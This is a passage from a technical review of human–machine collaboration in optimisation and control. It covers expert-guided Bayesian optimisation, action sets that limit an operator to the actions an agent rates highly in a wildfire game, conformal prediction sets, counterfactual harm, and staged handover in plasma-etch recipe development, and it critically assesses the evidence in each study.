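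Maximising total utility alone would make every alternative a copy of **x***, while maximising the determinant alone would scatter the alternatives across the search space regardless of their utility. An evolutionary algorithm therefore finds the Pareto front, which contains the sets of alternatives that cannot gain in one quantity without losing in the other. The program chooses the set at the knee of this front, where the front bends most sharply and further gains in one quantity start to require large losses in the other. This compromise is sensible, but it has not been proven to give a human chooser the best list.

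The expert then chooses from **x*** and the alternatives. Including **x*** matters most when the utility function has a single sharp peak, because a set chosen for both utility and spread could then have options on either side of the peak but none at the top. It also lets an expert with no opinion fall back on standard Bayesian optimisation by taking the highest-scoring option.

The expert sees each option's utility, predicted result and uncertainty, along with earlier results and pictures of the proposed designs. On one screen from a simulated bioprocess, all four recipes had a utility of 4.859. Three of them also had identical predicted results and uncertainties, although their light levels for the first 50 hours ranged from about 60 to 371 on a scale of 0 to 400. The model's outputs gave no basis for ranking these three, so someone who knew how the organism responds to light could choose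 among them without lowering the utility.

Other ways of spreading out proposals come from laboratories that run several experiments in parallel. Some programs assign a made-up result, usually the model's prediction, to each trial already chosen before choosing the next. *Batched Bayesian optimization by maximizing the probability of including the optimum* (2024) lists others, such as penalising points close to those already selected. Diversity keeps a laboratory that runs the whole batch from collecting the same information twice, while it gives a person choosing one experiment from a list real differences to judge. The paper also notes that these methods generally assume diversity helps exploration, but not necessarily the exploitation of what is already known. Late in a search, when the best trial is probably close to the current leader, a diverse list may lead the expert to choose one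 farther away.

The software company Citrine leaves it to users to diversify each batch of experiments. According to the company's own account, *Citrine Informatics* (2026), its platform ranks the top-scoring candidates and the user picks the batch from that list, because diversity formulas cannot use knowledge that nobody has yet turned into measurements. The company adds that automated selection becomes more appropriate as data accumulate.

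### How good the chooser has to be

To measure the effect of expertise, Savage and del Rio Chanona replaced the person with simulated choosers and ran searches on mathematical functions with known values. The "expert" always picked the option with the highest true value, and the "adversarial" chooser always picked the one with the lowest. The "trusting" chooser picked the option with the highest utility, which is standard Bayesian optimisation. A probabilistic chooser picked the best option with probability *p* and otherwise chose at random. For each kind of problem, they averaged results over 50 functions drawn from a Gaussian process.

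The table gives the results in two dimensions with four options on the list.

| Measurement noise, as a share of the function's range | Probabilistic chooser | Speed against standard Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | *p* = 75% | Faster, but only at this level of skill |
| 5% | *p* = 25% | About equal |
| 10% | *p* = 25% | Faster |

So the chooser had to be very good on the problems without noise. This contradicts the abstract, which says the method matches standard Bayesian optimisation even with an uninformed practitioner. That claim fits the noisy problems better.

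The 25% figure is ambiguous. Savage and del Rio Chanona treat a chooser with *p* = 25% and four options as purely random, but they define it as one that picks the best option a quarter of the time and otherwise picks any option at random. If the random pick can also land on the best option, this chooser finds it 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 44% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and the 75% chooser finds it 81% of the time.

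If the 25% chooser really was random, expertise doesn't explain its success under noise. A random pick from a diverse list adds exploration, which helps with some problems. A trial with people should therefore compare their choices with random picks from the same list as well as with standard Bayesian optimisation. Otherwise, gains that come from the list may be attributed to the people choosing from it.

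Part of the simulated expert's advantage under noise also comes from the design of the simulation. Noise makes the program's model less accurate, but the simulated expert still compares true values. Savage and del Rio Chanona suggest that real experts can mentally separate signal from noise, which their simulated experts did not need to do. The automatic method may also have performed worse under noise, since its utility function was then an approximation averaged over only eight sampled models.

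In tests with 2, 5 and 10 dimensions and 2.5% noise, the chooser labelled "random" matched or beat standard Bayesian optimisation. The perfect expert's lead over the automatic method shrank as the number of dimensions grew. Four options cover a tiny part of a ten-dimensional space, which may be why picking the best of them helped less.

On one two-dimensional function, lengthening the list from three options to six generally sped up the search. The adversarial chooser did slightly worse with six, because a longer list is more likely to include a bad option. Unlike simulated choosers, people find six options harder to compare than three, so these tests cannot show how long a real list should be.

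The results also depended on the shape of the function being optimised. On the Rastrigin function, a wide bowl covered in small bumps, all but the adversarial chooser performed about equally. On the Ackley function, which has one optimum far better than its other peaks, even random choices beat the automatic method. An expert can help more when a model fitted to a few points is likely to miss a major feature of the function.

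### Six postgraduates and two chemical processes

Savage and del Rio Chanona then recruited six chemical engineering postgraduates for two simulated tasks. One was to design a coiled tube reactor, choosing the coil's radius and pitch and three operating conditions so that fluid moved through it as evenly as possible. The other was to choose eight variables that set the light and nitrogen feed for a culture of cyanobacteria over 200 hours, to produce as much of a blue pigment as possible.

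Each student could propose up to eight starting designs and then chose from the program's lists for 32 rounds. For comparison, the researchers ran standard Bayesian optimisation 32 times on each task. On average, the students did better on both tasks. Their lead on the reactor narrowed during the search but lasted to the end.

The experiment cannot show how much of this came from the students' later choices, because their starting designs also differed from those of the automatic runs, and no group had only one of these advantages. In the bioprocess, Savage and del Rio Chanona report significant improvements during the initial stage. Most students had started with simple patterns, such as constant light or a steadily rising feed, which worked better than random profiles. That gain came from designing experiments by hand, before the program had offered any to choose from.

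The students' narrowing lead on the reactor may have a similar explanation. Good starting designs could have given them an early advantage that the automatic search gradually made up, even if their later choices were no better than the program's. The researchers could have tested this by giving each student's starting designs to the automatic optimiser and letting it continue alone. Any remaining difference would then have come from the students' later choices. The tests with simulated choosers isolate the effect of choice because they left out the expert's starting designs, but they don't measure how often a real student finds the best option.

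The reactor task may also have favoured the automatic method. To save time, the researchers ran 75 fluid simulations, fitted a Gaussian process to them and used its mean as the true answer. A Gaussian process is well suited to modelling such a function, and a student's knowledge of how real fluids behave could help only where the fitted function matched that behaviour.

The students' complaints were about refusing options. One said, "I wish I could say that I don't like any of the solutions." Another wanted to stop an option from coming back. A third knowingly chose a poor option just to get it off the list, which used up one of 32 trials. Options came back because rejecting them gave the program no data, so its uncertainty about them and their scores stayed high.

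The method lets experts enter their own design instead, but Savage and del Rio Chanona turned this off for the tests. They also kept rejections from altering the model because they feared a mistaken expert would steer the search away from the true optimum. Their worry is reasonable, but this choice meant that students had to use up experiments for their opinions to influence the model.

In *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development*, Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) give the expert a way to refuse a proposed experiment. Their program displays many candidate recipes for an antibody-producing cell culture on a Pareto front. The axes show the predicted yield, the model's uncertainty, how robust the yield is to small errors in carrying out the recipe, and the probability that the product is pure enough. If the predicted purity is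 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the probability that it exceeds a limit of 0.80 is Φ(0.4), or about 66%.

The expert sets a minimum on each axis, and the program removes every recipe that falls short. In the worked example, the expert required at least a 60% chance of sufficient purity and a predicted yield of at least 1,000 milligrams per litre, then picked the five remaining recipes with the most uncertain predictions. If no recipe passes, the expert can relax a limit or stop the search. The expert can also leave the final pick to the program, which makes the arrangement hybrid control. In simulation, the method beat standard Bayesian optimisation when the expert had perfect knowledge, but Stricker and colleagues say they did not design it to win such comparisons.

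### Learning from pairs

An expert's choices can inform later proposals as well as select the next trial. If a chemist repeatedly says which of two recipes looks better, a program can fit a model to the answers and use it when proposing more recipes. What the model learns depends on what the chemist was asked to judge.

In preferential Bayesian optimisation, people's comparisons define the goal. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) presents a method for people who struggle to write down what they want, such as how much purity they would give up for a higher yield. They compare plausible outcomes, and the program learns their priorities and searches for settings that satisfy them. The revised Optometrist Algorithm on C-2W used physicists' judgements of measured shots in a similar way.

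*Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons to collect predictions rather than preferences. Its method, CoExBO, asks the expert which of two untried settings is more likely to be the best. Unlike a preference for purity over yield, a prediction that one electrolyte will conduct better than another can be wrong, so a program that learns from such predictions needs some protection against mistakes.

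CoExBO first asks the expert to compare 100 random pairs of settings. It uses the answers to estimate the probability that the expert would prefer any one setting to any other, then scores each setting by averaging its probabilities against all the alternatives. In each round it offers two candidates. One maximises the ordinary upper confidence bound, and the other maximises a version that incorporates the expert's estimated preferences. The expert picks which one to run, and CoExBO updates its models with both the measurement and the choice.

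Adachi and colleagues tried this with four battery researchers who were looking for electrolytes that conduct well. One task used a well-known mixture and the other a mixture unfamiliar to all four. The researchers found good electrolytes faster with CoExBO than with the alternatives. They chose more accurately and progressed faster still when the program showed how much each ingredient had contributed to its scores. One participant relied heavily on the program's suggestions at first, which Adachi and colleagues call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even against other evidence. Another kept trusting personal preferences after the model had improved. The trial was too small to establish how common either habit is.

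*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) also tested explanations, given as rules, pictures or text, on people who were tuning parameters alongside Bayesian optimisation. Having an explanation mattered but its format did not, which agrees with the result from the four battery researchers.

### Guarantees against bad advice

Theorists measure the harm from bad advice by regret, the gap between the best possible result and the result obtained. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of trials, the average regret per trial shrinks towards zero. Standard Bayesian optimisation has this property when the true function is smooth enough and the kernel suits it. Under the same assumptions, a typical "no-harm" guarantee ensures that bad advice from a human cannot destroy this property. The guarantee covers only the speed of the search and does not protect equipment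 from damage.

Gupta, Shilton and colleagues (2023), in *BO-Muse*, avoid the problem by running two experiments in each round, one chosen by the person and one by the program. The program keeps searching whatever the person chooses, and the extra data can only improve its model. The worst-case regret therefore grows at the same rate as in standard Bayesian optimisation. But if the person's choices are useless, half the experiments are wasted.

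Gupta and colleagues also prove, under stronger assumptions, that a good expert speeds up the search. The error of the expert's mental model must shrink at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, and this model must need less data than the program's to learn the function. They expect experts to stay too close to familiar designs, so they make the program explore more by raising its weight on uncertainty by a factor of about 2.6.

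In Gupta and colleagues' trial, four people worked with BO-Muse and four worked alone, all tuning machine-learning classifiers with three initial designs and 30 further iterations. The people with BO-Muse did better. That supports giving experts an assistant, but complementarity would also require the pairs to beat the program working alone. Gupta and colleagues ran the program alone too, but in their stated conclusion they compare the pairs only with unaided people.

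Gupta and colleagues also let one expert use BO-Muse to design a shield against space debris. The expert ignored the program's suggestions for the first eight rounds, then began to borrow from them and arrived at an unusual design with a polymer layer in front of metal, the best found in the search. They present this work as a showcase, and a single case with no comparison cannot show that the expert would have missed the design without the program.

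CoExBO's guarantee depends on reducing the influence of the expert's beliefs on a fixed schedule. In round *t*, the program adds *γt*² times the variance of its own prediction to the variance of the expert's estimated beliefs, so the weight on those beliefs in the blended prediction can never exceed 1/(1 + *γt*²). With the researchers' setting of *γ* = 0.01, the limit is 50% in round 10, 20% in round 20 and about 6% in round 40. As the limit falls, the two candidates grow more alike until the expert's choice between them hardly matters, and the search becomes nearly the same as ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

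The proof assumes a finite set of possible settings and a model whose error bars contain the true function. Adachi and colleagues acknowledge that short-term performance may be worse than with the standard method. The timetable also reduces the influence of both good and bad experts. They justify this by arguing that human knowledge is most valuable early on. Engineers in a plasma-etching game also helped most at the start.

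Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, let the data set the level of trust. Their method, COBOL, asks the expert to accept or reject one proposal at a time. It works out an ordinary candidate and a second candidate that takes account of the expert's past answers. It considers the expert-guided candidate only if this passes two checks:

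- its most optimistic prediction must be at least as good as the best pessimistic prediction anywhere, so that it could still be the optimum;
- its uncertainty must be at least 1/*η* of the ordinary candidate's, or one third at the usual setting of *η* = 3, so that the trial will teach the model something.

If the candidate fails either check, the program runs the ordinary candidate without asking. If it passes, the program asks the expert, unless earlier answers make the verdict clear. A rejection sends the program back for a different candidate without using up an experiment, which is what the postgraduates had wanted. A mistaken rejection can't permanently rule out the optimum, because the program runs ordinary candidates without asking the expert. For the same reason, the expert can't rely on a rejection to prevent an unsafe experiment.

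Xu and colleagues prove that total regret grows no faster than in the standard method even if the expert gives deliberately bad advice, although *η* = 3 makes the bound 1.25 times as large. They also prove that the program asks the expert less and less often. Both proofs assume that the true function and the expert's beliefs are smooth and that those beliefs stay fixed, but real experts learn during a search. Xu and colleagues say the protection against bad advice still holds when beliefs change, so the result about less frequent questions is more likely to fail.

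Xu and colleagues do not guarantee that good advice will help COBOL. An algorithm that gains a lot from trusting experts must lose something when they are wrong, and they chose to limit the loss. They also describe a modified version that does guarantee an improvement, but only on the strong assumption that the expert's advice is helpful. *HapBO* (2026) makes this trade-off differently, for experts who state their beliefs in ordinary language. Those beliefs can reduce a candidate's score to no less than a tenth of its original value. Without noise, the error bound grows by at most a factor of ten, and it does not grow at all if the expert is right about the optimum, even if the expert is wrong elsewhere. A factor of ten does not change the long-run convergence rate but could matter a great deal in a search of 30 trials.

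Four battery experts with postdoctoral-level knowledge took part in the tests of COBOL. Before the searches began, they labelled 50 random recipes for each task. A model fitted to these labels then replaced them during the searches, so the researchers could repeat each search ten times, but no expert judged COBOL's proposals live. For comparison, the experts also picked trials without the program's help. On two tasks with fairly familiar electrolytes, COBOL beat every alternative. On two with new kinds of material, the experts' own picks were worse than random. Two methods that relied more on the experts did poorly on these tasks, while COBOL performed about as well as standard Bayesian optimisation. Xu and colleagues had predicted on which tasks the experts would help or hinder the search, based only on how new the materials were.

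### When there are only a few shots

*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, 2026) adapts CoExBO to laser fusion, where a laser pulse crushes a fuel pellet and five numbers describe the pulse's shape. A facility typically fires five to ten shots a day, and researchers get only a few experimental days a year. The program therefore starts with a model trained on related tasks, which can include simulations and past experiments. Experts resist labelling many random pairs, so they first mark the ranges they consider promising and compare pairs only within those.

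For each shot, the physicist chooses between a candidate based on data alone and one that also reflects the experts' preferences. The program shows how each pulse parameter affected its scores, and the physicists used these explanations to check suggestions against known physics before accepting or overriding them. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues report higher energy yields than with existing Bayesian optimisation methods.

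They kept CoExBO's gradual reduction of the expert's influence but replaced the upper confidence bound with expected improvement. Adachi and colleagues had proved their guarantee only for the upper confidence bound. Even a full proof would be of little help here, because at CoExBO's usual setting the expert's beliefs can still carry up to half the weight at the tenth shot, and the day's laser time may be over by then.

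## Limiting the operator to the actions a machine rates highly

Bayesian optimisation suits a search with a few dozen trials and minutes to think between them. In the wildfire game of Straitouri and colleagues, the player has to act at every step as the fire spreads. The researchers had already trained an AI agent on 150,000 simulated games, so it could score every possible action at once. In this form of hybrid control, the system removes the low-scoring actions and the player must choose from the rest.

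### How the margin sets the choices

The agent's score *q*(*a*) estimates the total reward from taking action *a* now and playing as well as possible afterwards. In each state the system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

*q̃*(*a*) = (*q*(*a*) − *q*<sub>min</sub>) / (*q*<sub>max</sub> − *q*<sub>min</sub>)

The best action always enters the action set. Any other action enters if

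*q̃*(*a*) + *W* ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is a margin between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes in advance. *W* is a small random boost, the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Every action except the best gets the same boost, so the set always consists of the agent's highest-ranked actions, and chance affects only how many it includes.

Suppose five tiles of forest are burning and the agent scores the option of watering each one.

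| Tile | Agent's score | Scaled score | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 1.00 | In | In | In |
| B | −21 | 0.95 | Out | In | In |
| C | −22.2 | 0.89 | Out | In 32% of the time | In |
| D | −30 | 0.50 | Out | Out | In |
| E | −40 | 0.00 | Out | Out | In |

At ε = 0, tile B would need a boost of 0.05, or five standard deviations, to qualify, which happens less than once in a million draws. In practice the player can click only on A, so the agent determines the action. At ε = 0.1, tile C needs a boost of one standard deviation to qualify. At ε = 1, even the worst action qualifies, and the player can choose as freely as someone without the system.

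Rescaling makes ε a share of the gap between the best and worst actions in that state rather than a fixed amount of reward. One very bad action can therefore bring mediocre ones into the set. If tile E scored −120 instead of −40, the scaled score of D would rise from 0.50 to 0.90 and D would enter the set at ε = 0.1, although the agent's estimate for D would still be ten points below its estimate for A. When there are only two actions to score, one gets 1 and the other 0, so the player has no choice until ε is close to 1.

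### Why the average reward changes smoothly

Without the boost, tile C would be out of the set at ε = 0.109 and in it at 0.111. With the boost, its chance of entering climbs from 32% at ε = 0.10 to 62% at 0.105 and 100% at 0.11. Straitouri and colleagues prove that moving ε by a small amount δ changes the probabilities of the possible sets by a total of at most

2√2 δ / (σ√π)

where σ is the standard deviation behind the boost. At σ = 0.01 this is about 160δ, however many actions there are. The average reward depends on ε only through these probabilities, so it can't jump either. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit on its steepness Lipschitz continuous.

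The proven limit on the slope of the reward curve is very loose. It is about 160 *r*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ)², where *r*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step and γ is the discount factor of 0.99. The denominator is 0.0001, so the theorem allows a slope of about 1.6 million times *r*<sub>max</sub> in a game whose total reward lies between about −100 and 0. The theorem rules out jumps in the curve but gives no useful estimate of how gentle the curve is.

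### Searching for the best margin

The best ε depends on how well people choose, so a designer can find it only by having people play. Each game gives one noisy result for one value of ε. Statisticians call this a bandit problem. The algorithm of Straitouri and colleagues can avoid testing every value because the reward varies smoothly with ε.

1. It splits the range from 0 to 1 into two halves.
2. People play four games at the midpoint of each half, ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.75, and the algorithm averages the results.
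3. It drops any interval whose average trails the best by more than (2 + *L*/2)ℓ, where ℓ is the interval's length and *L* is an assumed limit on the slope.
4. It halves the remaining intervals and repeats the process with 16 games per midpoint, then 64, and so on.
5. When the budget of games runs out, it returns the midpoint with the best average.

The allowance in the third step covers noise and the change in reward between an interval's midpoint and its edges. The researchers assumed *L* = 150, which makes the allowance 38.5 points in the first round and half as much in each later round. The search therefore discards little at first and narrows in later rounds.

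They tested the algorithm by replaying recorded games rather than running it on new players. It found the best margin, and for the same number of games it came closer to that margin than a search that spread its games evenly over 100 intervals. They also prove that the shortfall from the best margin shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−1/(*d*+β)</sup>, where *n* is the number of games, β controls how fast the games per interval grow, and *d* measures how widely the near-best margins are scattered. With *d* = 1 and β = 2, halving the shortfall takes eight times as many games. But the theorem holds only with a certain probability, and at β = 2, the value used in the tests, its bound on the chance of failure is above 100%, so the evidence for the algorithm in this setting comes only from the replayed games.

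### The wildfire experiment

The game is played on a 10 by 10 grid of tiles. Each healthy tile shows one to nine trees, which represent a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 that a burning neighbour will set it alight in one step. A tile with five trees and two burning neighbours catches fire with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. A burning tile goes out by itself after three steps. The player waters one burning tile per step, which stops it from spreading fire but doesn't save it. The player loses a point for every tile that catches fire.

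The 1,600 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They earned £9 an hour, and the top tenth got double. After a tutorial and a short quiz, each played ten games. The games covered about 40 values of ε, with 400 games at each value.

Players did best with margins between 0.08 and 0.12. They earned an average of 29.65% more reward than unaided players and 2.31% more than the agent alone, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.01).

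Because the rewards are negative, a reward 30% higher is 30% closer to zero, which means the players lost about 30% fewer tiles. If unaided players lose 40 tiles in an average game, the two percentages give the other rows of this table.

| Who chooses | Tiles lost | Tiles saved |
|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 40 | 60 |
| Agent alone | 28.8 | 71.2 |
| Player choosing from action sets | 28.1 | 71.9 |

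In the same results, aided players saved 20% more tiles than unaided players and 0.9% more than the agent alone. The agent alone lost about 28% fewer tiles than unaided players, so it accounted for nearly all of the 30% reduction. In this example, the players' choices saved less than one extra tile per game. They could not have saved more than 1.7 extra tiles even if unaided players had lost the whole forest.

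### What the players added

In the mathematical model, the person may have information that the agent lacks, such as what a doctor learns by talking with a patient. The players had no such advantage in the game, because the agent's input was the same game state they saw on their screens. The players must therefore have contributed by correcting the agent's mistakes among actions it rated almost equal. The agent can make such mistakes because its neural network only approximates the value of each action. Each score also assumes perfect play afterwards, so it can overrate an action that works only if the player follows it with the right moves.

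A program might have made the same corrections. While planning the study, the researchers simulated players that chose from action sets by simple rules, such as watering the burning tile whose healthy neighbours hold the most trees. They used these simulations to pick the range of ε, but they don't report whether simulated players choosing from the sets would also beat the agent. If so, fully automatic control could match the human players. The study also had no group that picked from the sets at random, and neither did the trial of Savage and del Rio Chanona.

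The players' lead over the agent is probably also somewhat overstated. Straitouri and colleagues looked at about 40 margins and reported the best band, but did not test the margin they found on a new group of players. Choosing the best result in this way favours margins that did well partly by luck. Players also beat the agent at several other values of ε, so luck probably does not explain the whole lead, but a second experiment is needed to check a lead of 2.31%. They published the study in conference proceedings in May 2026 with the same main figures, and no one appears to have replicated it since.

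They argue that, by design, a person using the system does at least as well on average as the person or the agent alone, because ε = 1 reproduces the unaided person and ε = 0 reproduces the agent, so the best margin can't be worse than either. This is correct if the search finds the best margin and later operators and conditions resemble those of the trial. If a plant changes its raw material, the old margin could become wrong without anyone noticing.

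The players were also beginners whom the agent easily outplayed. Experienced operators might use a wider set well or lose more from a narrow one. The system uses one ε for every state. An operator probably needs more freedom in conditions that the agent rarely met in training, and the researchers suggest letting ε vary. The system also needs a list of separate actions to score. Most plant settings are continuous, and dividing them into steps quickly produces too many combinations. Twenty settings like those in the C-2U searches, at five levels each, would give 95 trillion combinations.

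### A margin for the whole course of actions

The wildfire system applies its margin to each step separately, so small losses can add up over a game. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, had worked out a stricter version. They valued an action by assuming that the person will make the worst permitted choice at every later step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) min<sub>*a′* ∈ Π(*s′*)</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

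*R* is the immediate reward, *T* is the probability of moving to state *s′*, and Π(*s′*) is the set of actions offered there. Their program adds actions to the sets only while this worst-case value stays above (1 − ε) times the best achievable value. If the model is right and ε = 0.02, someone who always chooses the worst permitted action still gets at least 98% of the best expected reward.

They applied this method to data from a depression treatment trial with more than 4,000 patients. For patients with the mildest symptoms at the second stage, the program offered one treatment at ε = 0.01 and four at ε = 0.02. The search took two minutes for 304 combinations of state and treatment, and the time grows exponentially with that number. A 10 by 10 forest has more than 10<sup>47</sup> possible states, far too many for this method.

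Medicine also provides a better reason for human choice than the wildfire game does. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that offers clinicians treatments with nearly equal expected results, so that they can take account of side effects and the patient's preferences. The program's score omits these factors, and choosing among the near-equal treatments lowers the expected score at most slightly.

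### Prediction sets

The idea of forcing people to choose from the set came from classification tasks, such as saying what a picture shows. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed that a classifier narrow down the possible labels and the person pick one of those left. That first work tested only simulated experts, as *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) points out. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, then collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 noisy images in 16 categories.

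Their sets rely on conformal prediction, a method that uses a classifier's past errors to decide how many labels to include. The designer takes *m* images with known labels and records, for each, 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The cutoff is the ⌈(*m* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these numbers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new image, the set contains every label for which 1 minus the classifier's probability is at or below the cutoff. With *m* = 120, as in the study, and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 109th smallest number. The set then contains the correct label for about 90% of new images, if they resemble the old ones. A lower α leaves out the correct label less often but makes the sets larger and the choice harder.

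The margin in the wildfire system has no such guarantee. Nobody has a collection of fires labelled with the correct action, so ε = 0.1 does not mean the best action is in the set 90% of the time.

The two studies also search for the best cutoff differently. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assumed that someone who finds the correct label in a long set would also have found it in a shorter set that still contained it, so one answer gives information about many cutoffs. In the wildfire game, a different set could have led to a different action and then a different fire, so that study had to rely on smoothness instead.

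Working alone, people labelled 76.0% of the images correctly and the classifier labelled 84.8% correctly. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared a version of the system that forced people to choose from the prediction set with one that had an "Other" option, which let them name any label. The forced version gave higher accuracy across the range of competitive cutoffs. With the freer version, people missed a correct label inside the set more often than they found one outside it. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), the main reason for restricting people is that choosing outside the set helps only those who can tell when to do so.

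### When the set leaves out the right answer

A person who must choose from a set that omits the right answer will make a mistake, even if they knew the answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, use the term "counterfactual harm" for cases where a person would have been right alone but is wrong because of the system. Under their main assumption, the frequency of this harm is the share of cases in which the person alone is right and the set omits the correct label.

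Suppose people alone get 77 of 100 images right. If a system blocks two of those correct answers but helps people get ten of the other 23 right, accuracy rises to 85%. This average doesn't show that the system caused harm in 2% of cases.

A designer can estimate this harm from records of people working unaided, before anyone uses the system. To keep it below a limit α, the designer counts the harmful omissions *k* among *n* recorded answers and widens the sets until

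(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 500 answers and a limit of 1%, the sets may omit the correct label in at most four of the cases that people got right. The method assumes that shortening a set never turns a correct answer into a wrong one if the correct label remains. No experiment can check this for an individual, because nobody can see the same image for the first time twice. Experiments can check a weaker assumption about averages, but under that assumption the method gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

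In tests on the noisy images, every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so a designer had to give up some accuracy to meet it. The method also counts all errors as equally bad, which would be a serious weakness in a plant where one wrong setting wastes a batch and another causes a fire.

This harm is harder to measure in control because the logs rarely show what the right action would have been. The wildfire study reports average rewards, not how often the system blocked a better move. Its players and agent also saw the same grid, so it could not test the most worrying case, in which the operator knows something the agent does not. Suppose a level gauge sticks, but an operator can see through a window that the tank is filling. The agent scores its actions on the false reading and may rate closing the inlet valve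 poorly. If the rating is too low, the operator can't take the action they know is right, because a fixed margin will not widen to include it. A filter based on physical safety limits instead removes actions that would break a limit, regardless of how the agent scores them.

### Advice that people may ignore

An operator who can override the set could close that valve, so the loss from making the set optional matters. Milani Fard and Pineau tested optional sets in a game where players clicked through Wikipedia, trying to reach as many pages containing a target word as they could in ten moves. A program highlighted the words it rated within a margin of ε = 0.1, but players could click on any word. The table gives the average number of pages found.

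| Target word | Program alone | People alone | People with hints | *p*, hints against no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

People with hints did better than people or the program alone, so combining the two to beat either alone doesn't always require restricting people's choices. The hints helped little with "animal", for which the program was much weaker than the players. The comparison with the program is less convincing because the program alone clicked on a random keyword from its best topic, while people could pick the most promising one. Milani Fard and Pineau also collected enough data for only four of their seven target words.

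The results of the two studies probably differ because people were at least about as good as the program in the Wikipedia game but clearly worse than the image classifier. Departing from the program's advice therefore did little harm, while choosing outside the classifier's set was usually a mistake. By that reasoning, restricting the wildfire players to the highlighted tiles should have helped them too, but no group in that study could see the highlighted tiles and still click on others, so the gain may have come from the highlighting alone.

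A program can also offer simple tips instead of a set of actions. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2026) used a program to extract such tips from records of play and tested them in randomised experiments with a virtual kitchen game. A player given a tip can still choose any action, and can use the tip when no program is scoring the options.

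In some newer classification methods, the person draws up the first set. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person lists the plausible answers and the program refines the list. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends this to several rounds, in which the program should recover answers the person missed without removing correct ones. In the case of the stuck gauge, the operator would include closing the valve in the list, and the program would have to keep the rate at which it removes correct entries within a limit. Neither method has been tested in a control task, where the program would also need a way to learn which entries were correct.

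## Handing plasma-etch development from engineer to algorithm

In the wildfire game, the program and the player shared every decision. Hybrid control can also divide the work by phase, with a person making the early decisions and a machine the later ones. Lam Research, an American maker of chip-factory equipment, tested this division on a simulated manufacturing process. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) compared engineers working alone, algorithms working alone, and a hybrid they call "human first–computer last".

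### The virtual process game

The players had to develop a recipe for a plasma etch, in which ions and reactive gases cut a hole into a film of silicon dioxide. The hole is about 200 nanometres wide and more than ten times as deep. A recipe has 11 settings, including the pressure, two plasma powers, several gas flows and the wafer temperature. For each recipe, a simulator returned six measurements, such as the etch rate and the width of the hole, and a picture of the hole in cross-section. A recipe succeeded if all six measurements met their targets, as about one in 35,000 random recipes did.

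The players used a simulator because real wafers vary, which would have made the results harder to compare, and because each experiment on them costs more than $1,000. Every player worked on the same simulated process and paid realistic prices of $1,000 per recipe plus $1,000 per batch. A batch of four recipes therefore cost $5,000, or $1,250 per recipe, while a recipe run on its own cost $2,000. Players aimed to reach the target for the least money.

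Six process engineers with doctorates played. Three were seniors who had each worked for over seven years, and the other three were juniors still in their first year. Three people with no relevant experience played for reference. Three Bayesian optimisation algorithms also played, with no training on etching and without using the pictures. Each algorithm began with 32 random recipes and then ran one recipe per batch.

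### Engineers, algorithms and the handover

The best senior engineer spent $105,000 to reach the target, testing 84 recipes in batches of four. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress. All the engineers improved quickly at first, then slowed as they tried to get all six measurements right at once. Kanarik and colleagues call these two stages rough tuning and fine-tuning.

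Kanarik and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped any run that reached $105,000, the amount the engineer had spent. Only 13 of the 300 runs met the target for less. The team let one run continue past that limit, and it cost $739,000. The algorithms did poorly partly because each run opened with 32 random recipes, which cost at least $33,000 under the cost rule. That left the algorithm at most 36 choices of its own before it reached the limit.

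For the hybrid, Kanarik and colleagues marked five handover points, A to E, in the best engineer's record. At each point, the algorithm took over with all the engineer's data up to then and a narrower range for the settings. The table shows how often each algorithm reached the target for less than $105,000, including the engineer's spending.

| Algorithm | Alone | Handover at A, the earliest point |
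|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Under 1% | 20% |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 2% | 43% |
| Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |

Handing over at A was still more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. All three algorithms did best at C, where the Gaussian process's median cost was $52,000. In the talk *Big data, little data, and virtual twins*, Gottscho (2024), a co-author of the study, gives a success rate of 99% for a handover later than A.

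### Why the cost curve is V-shaped

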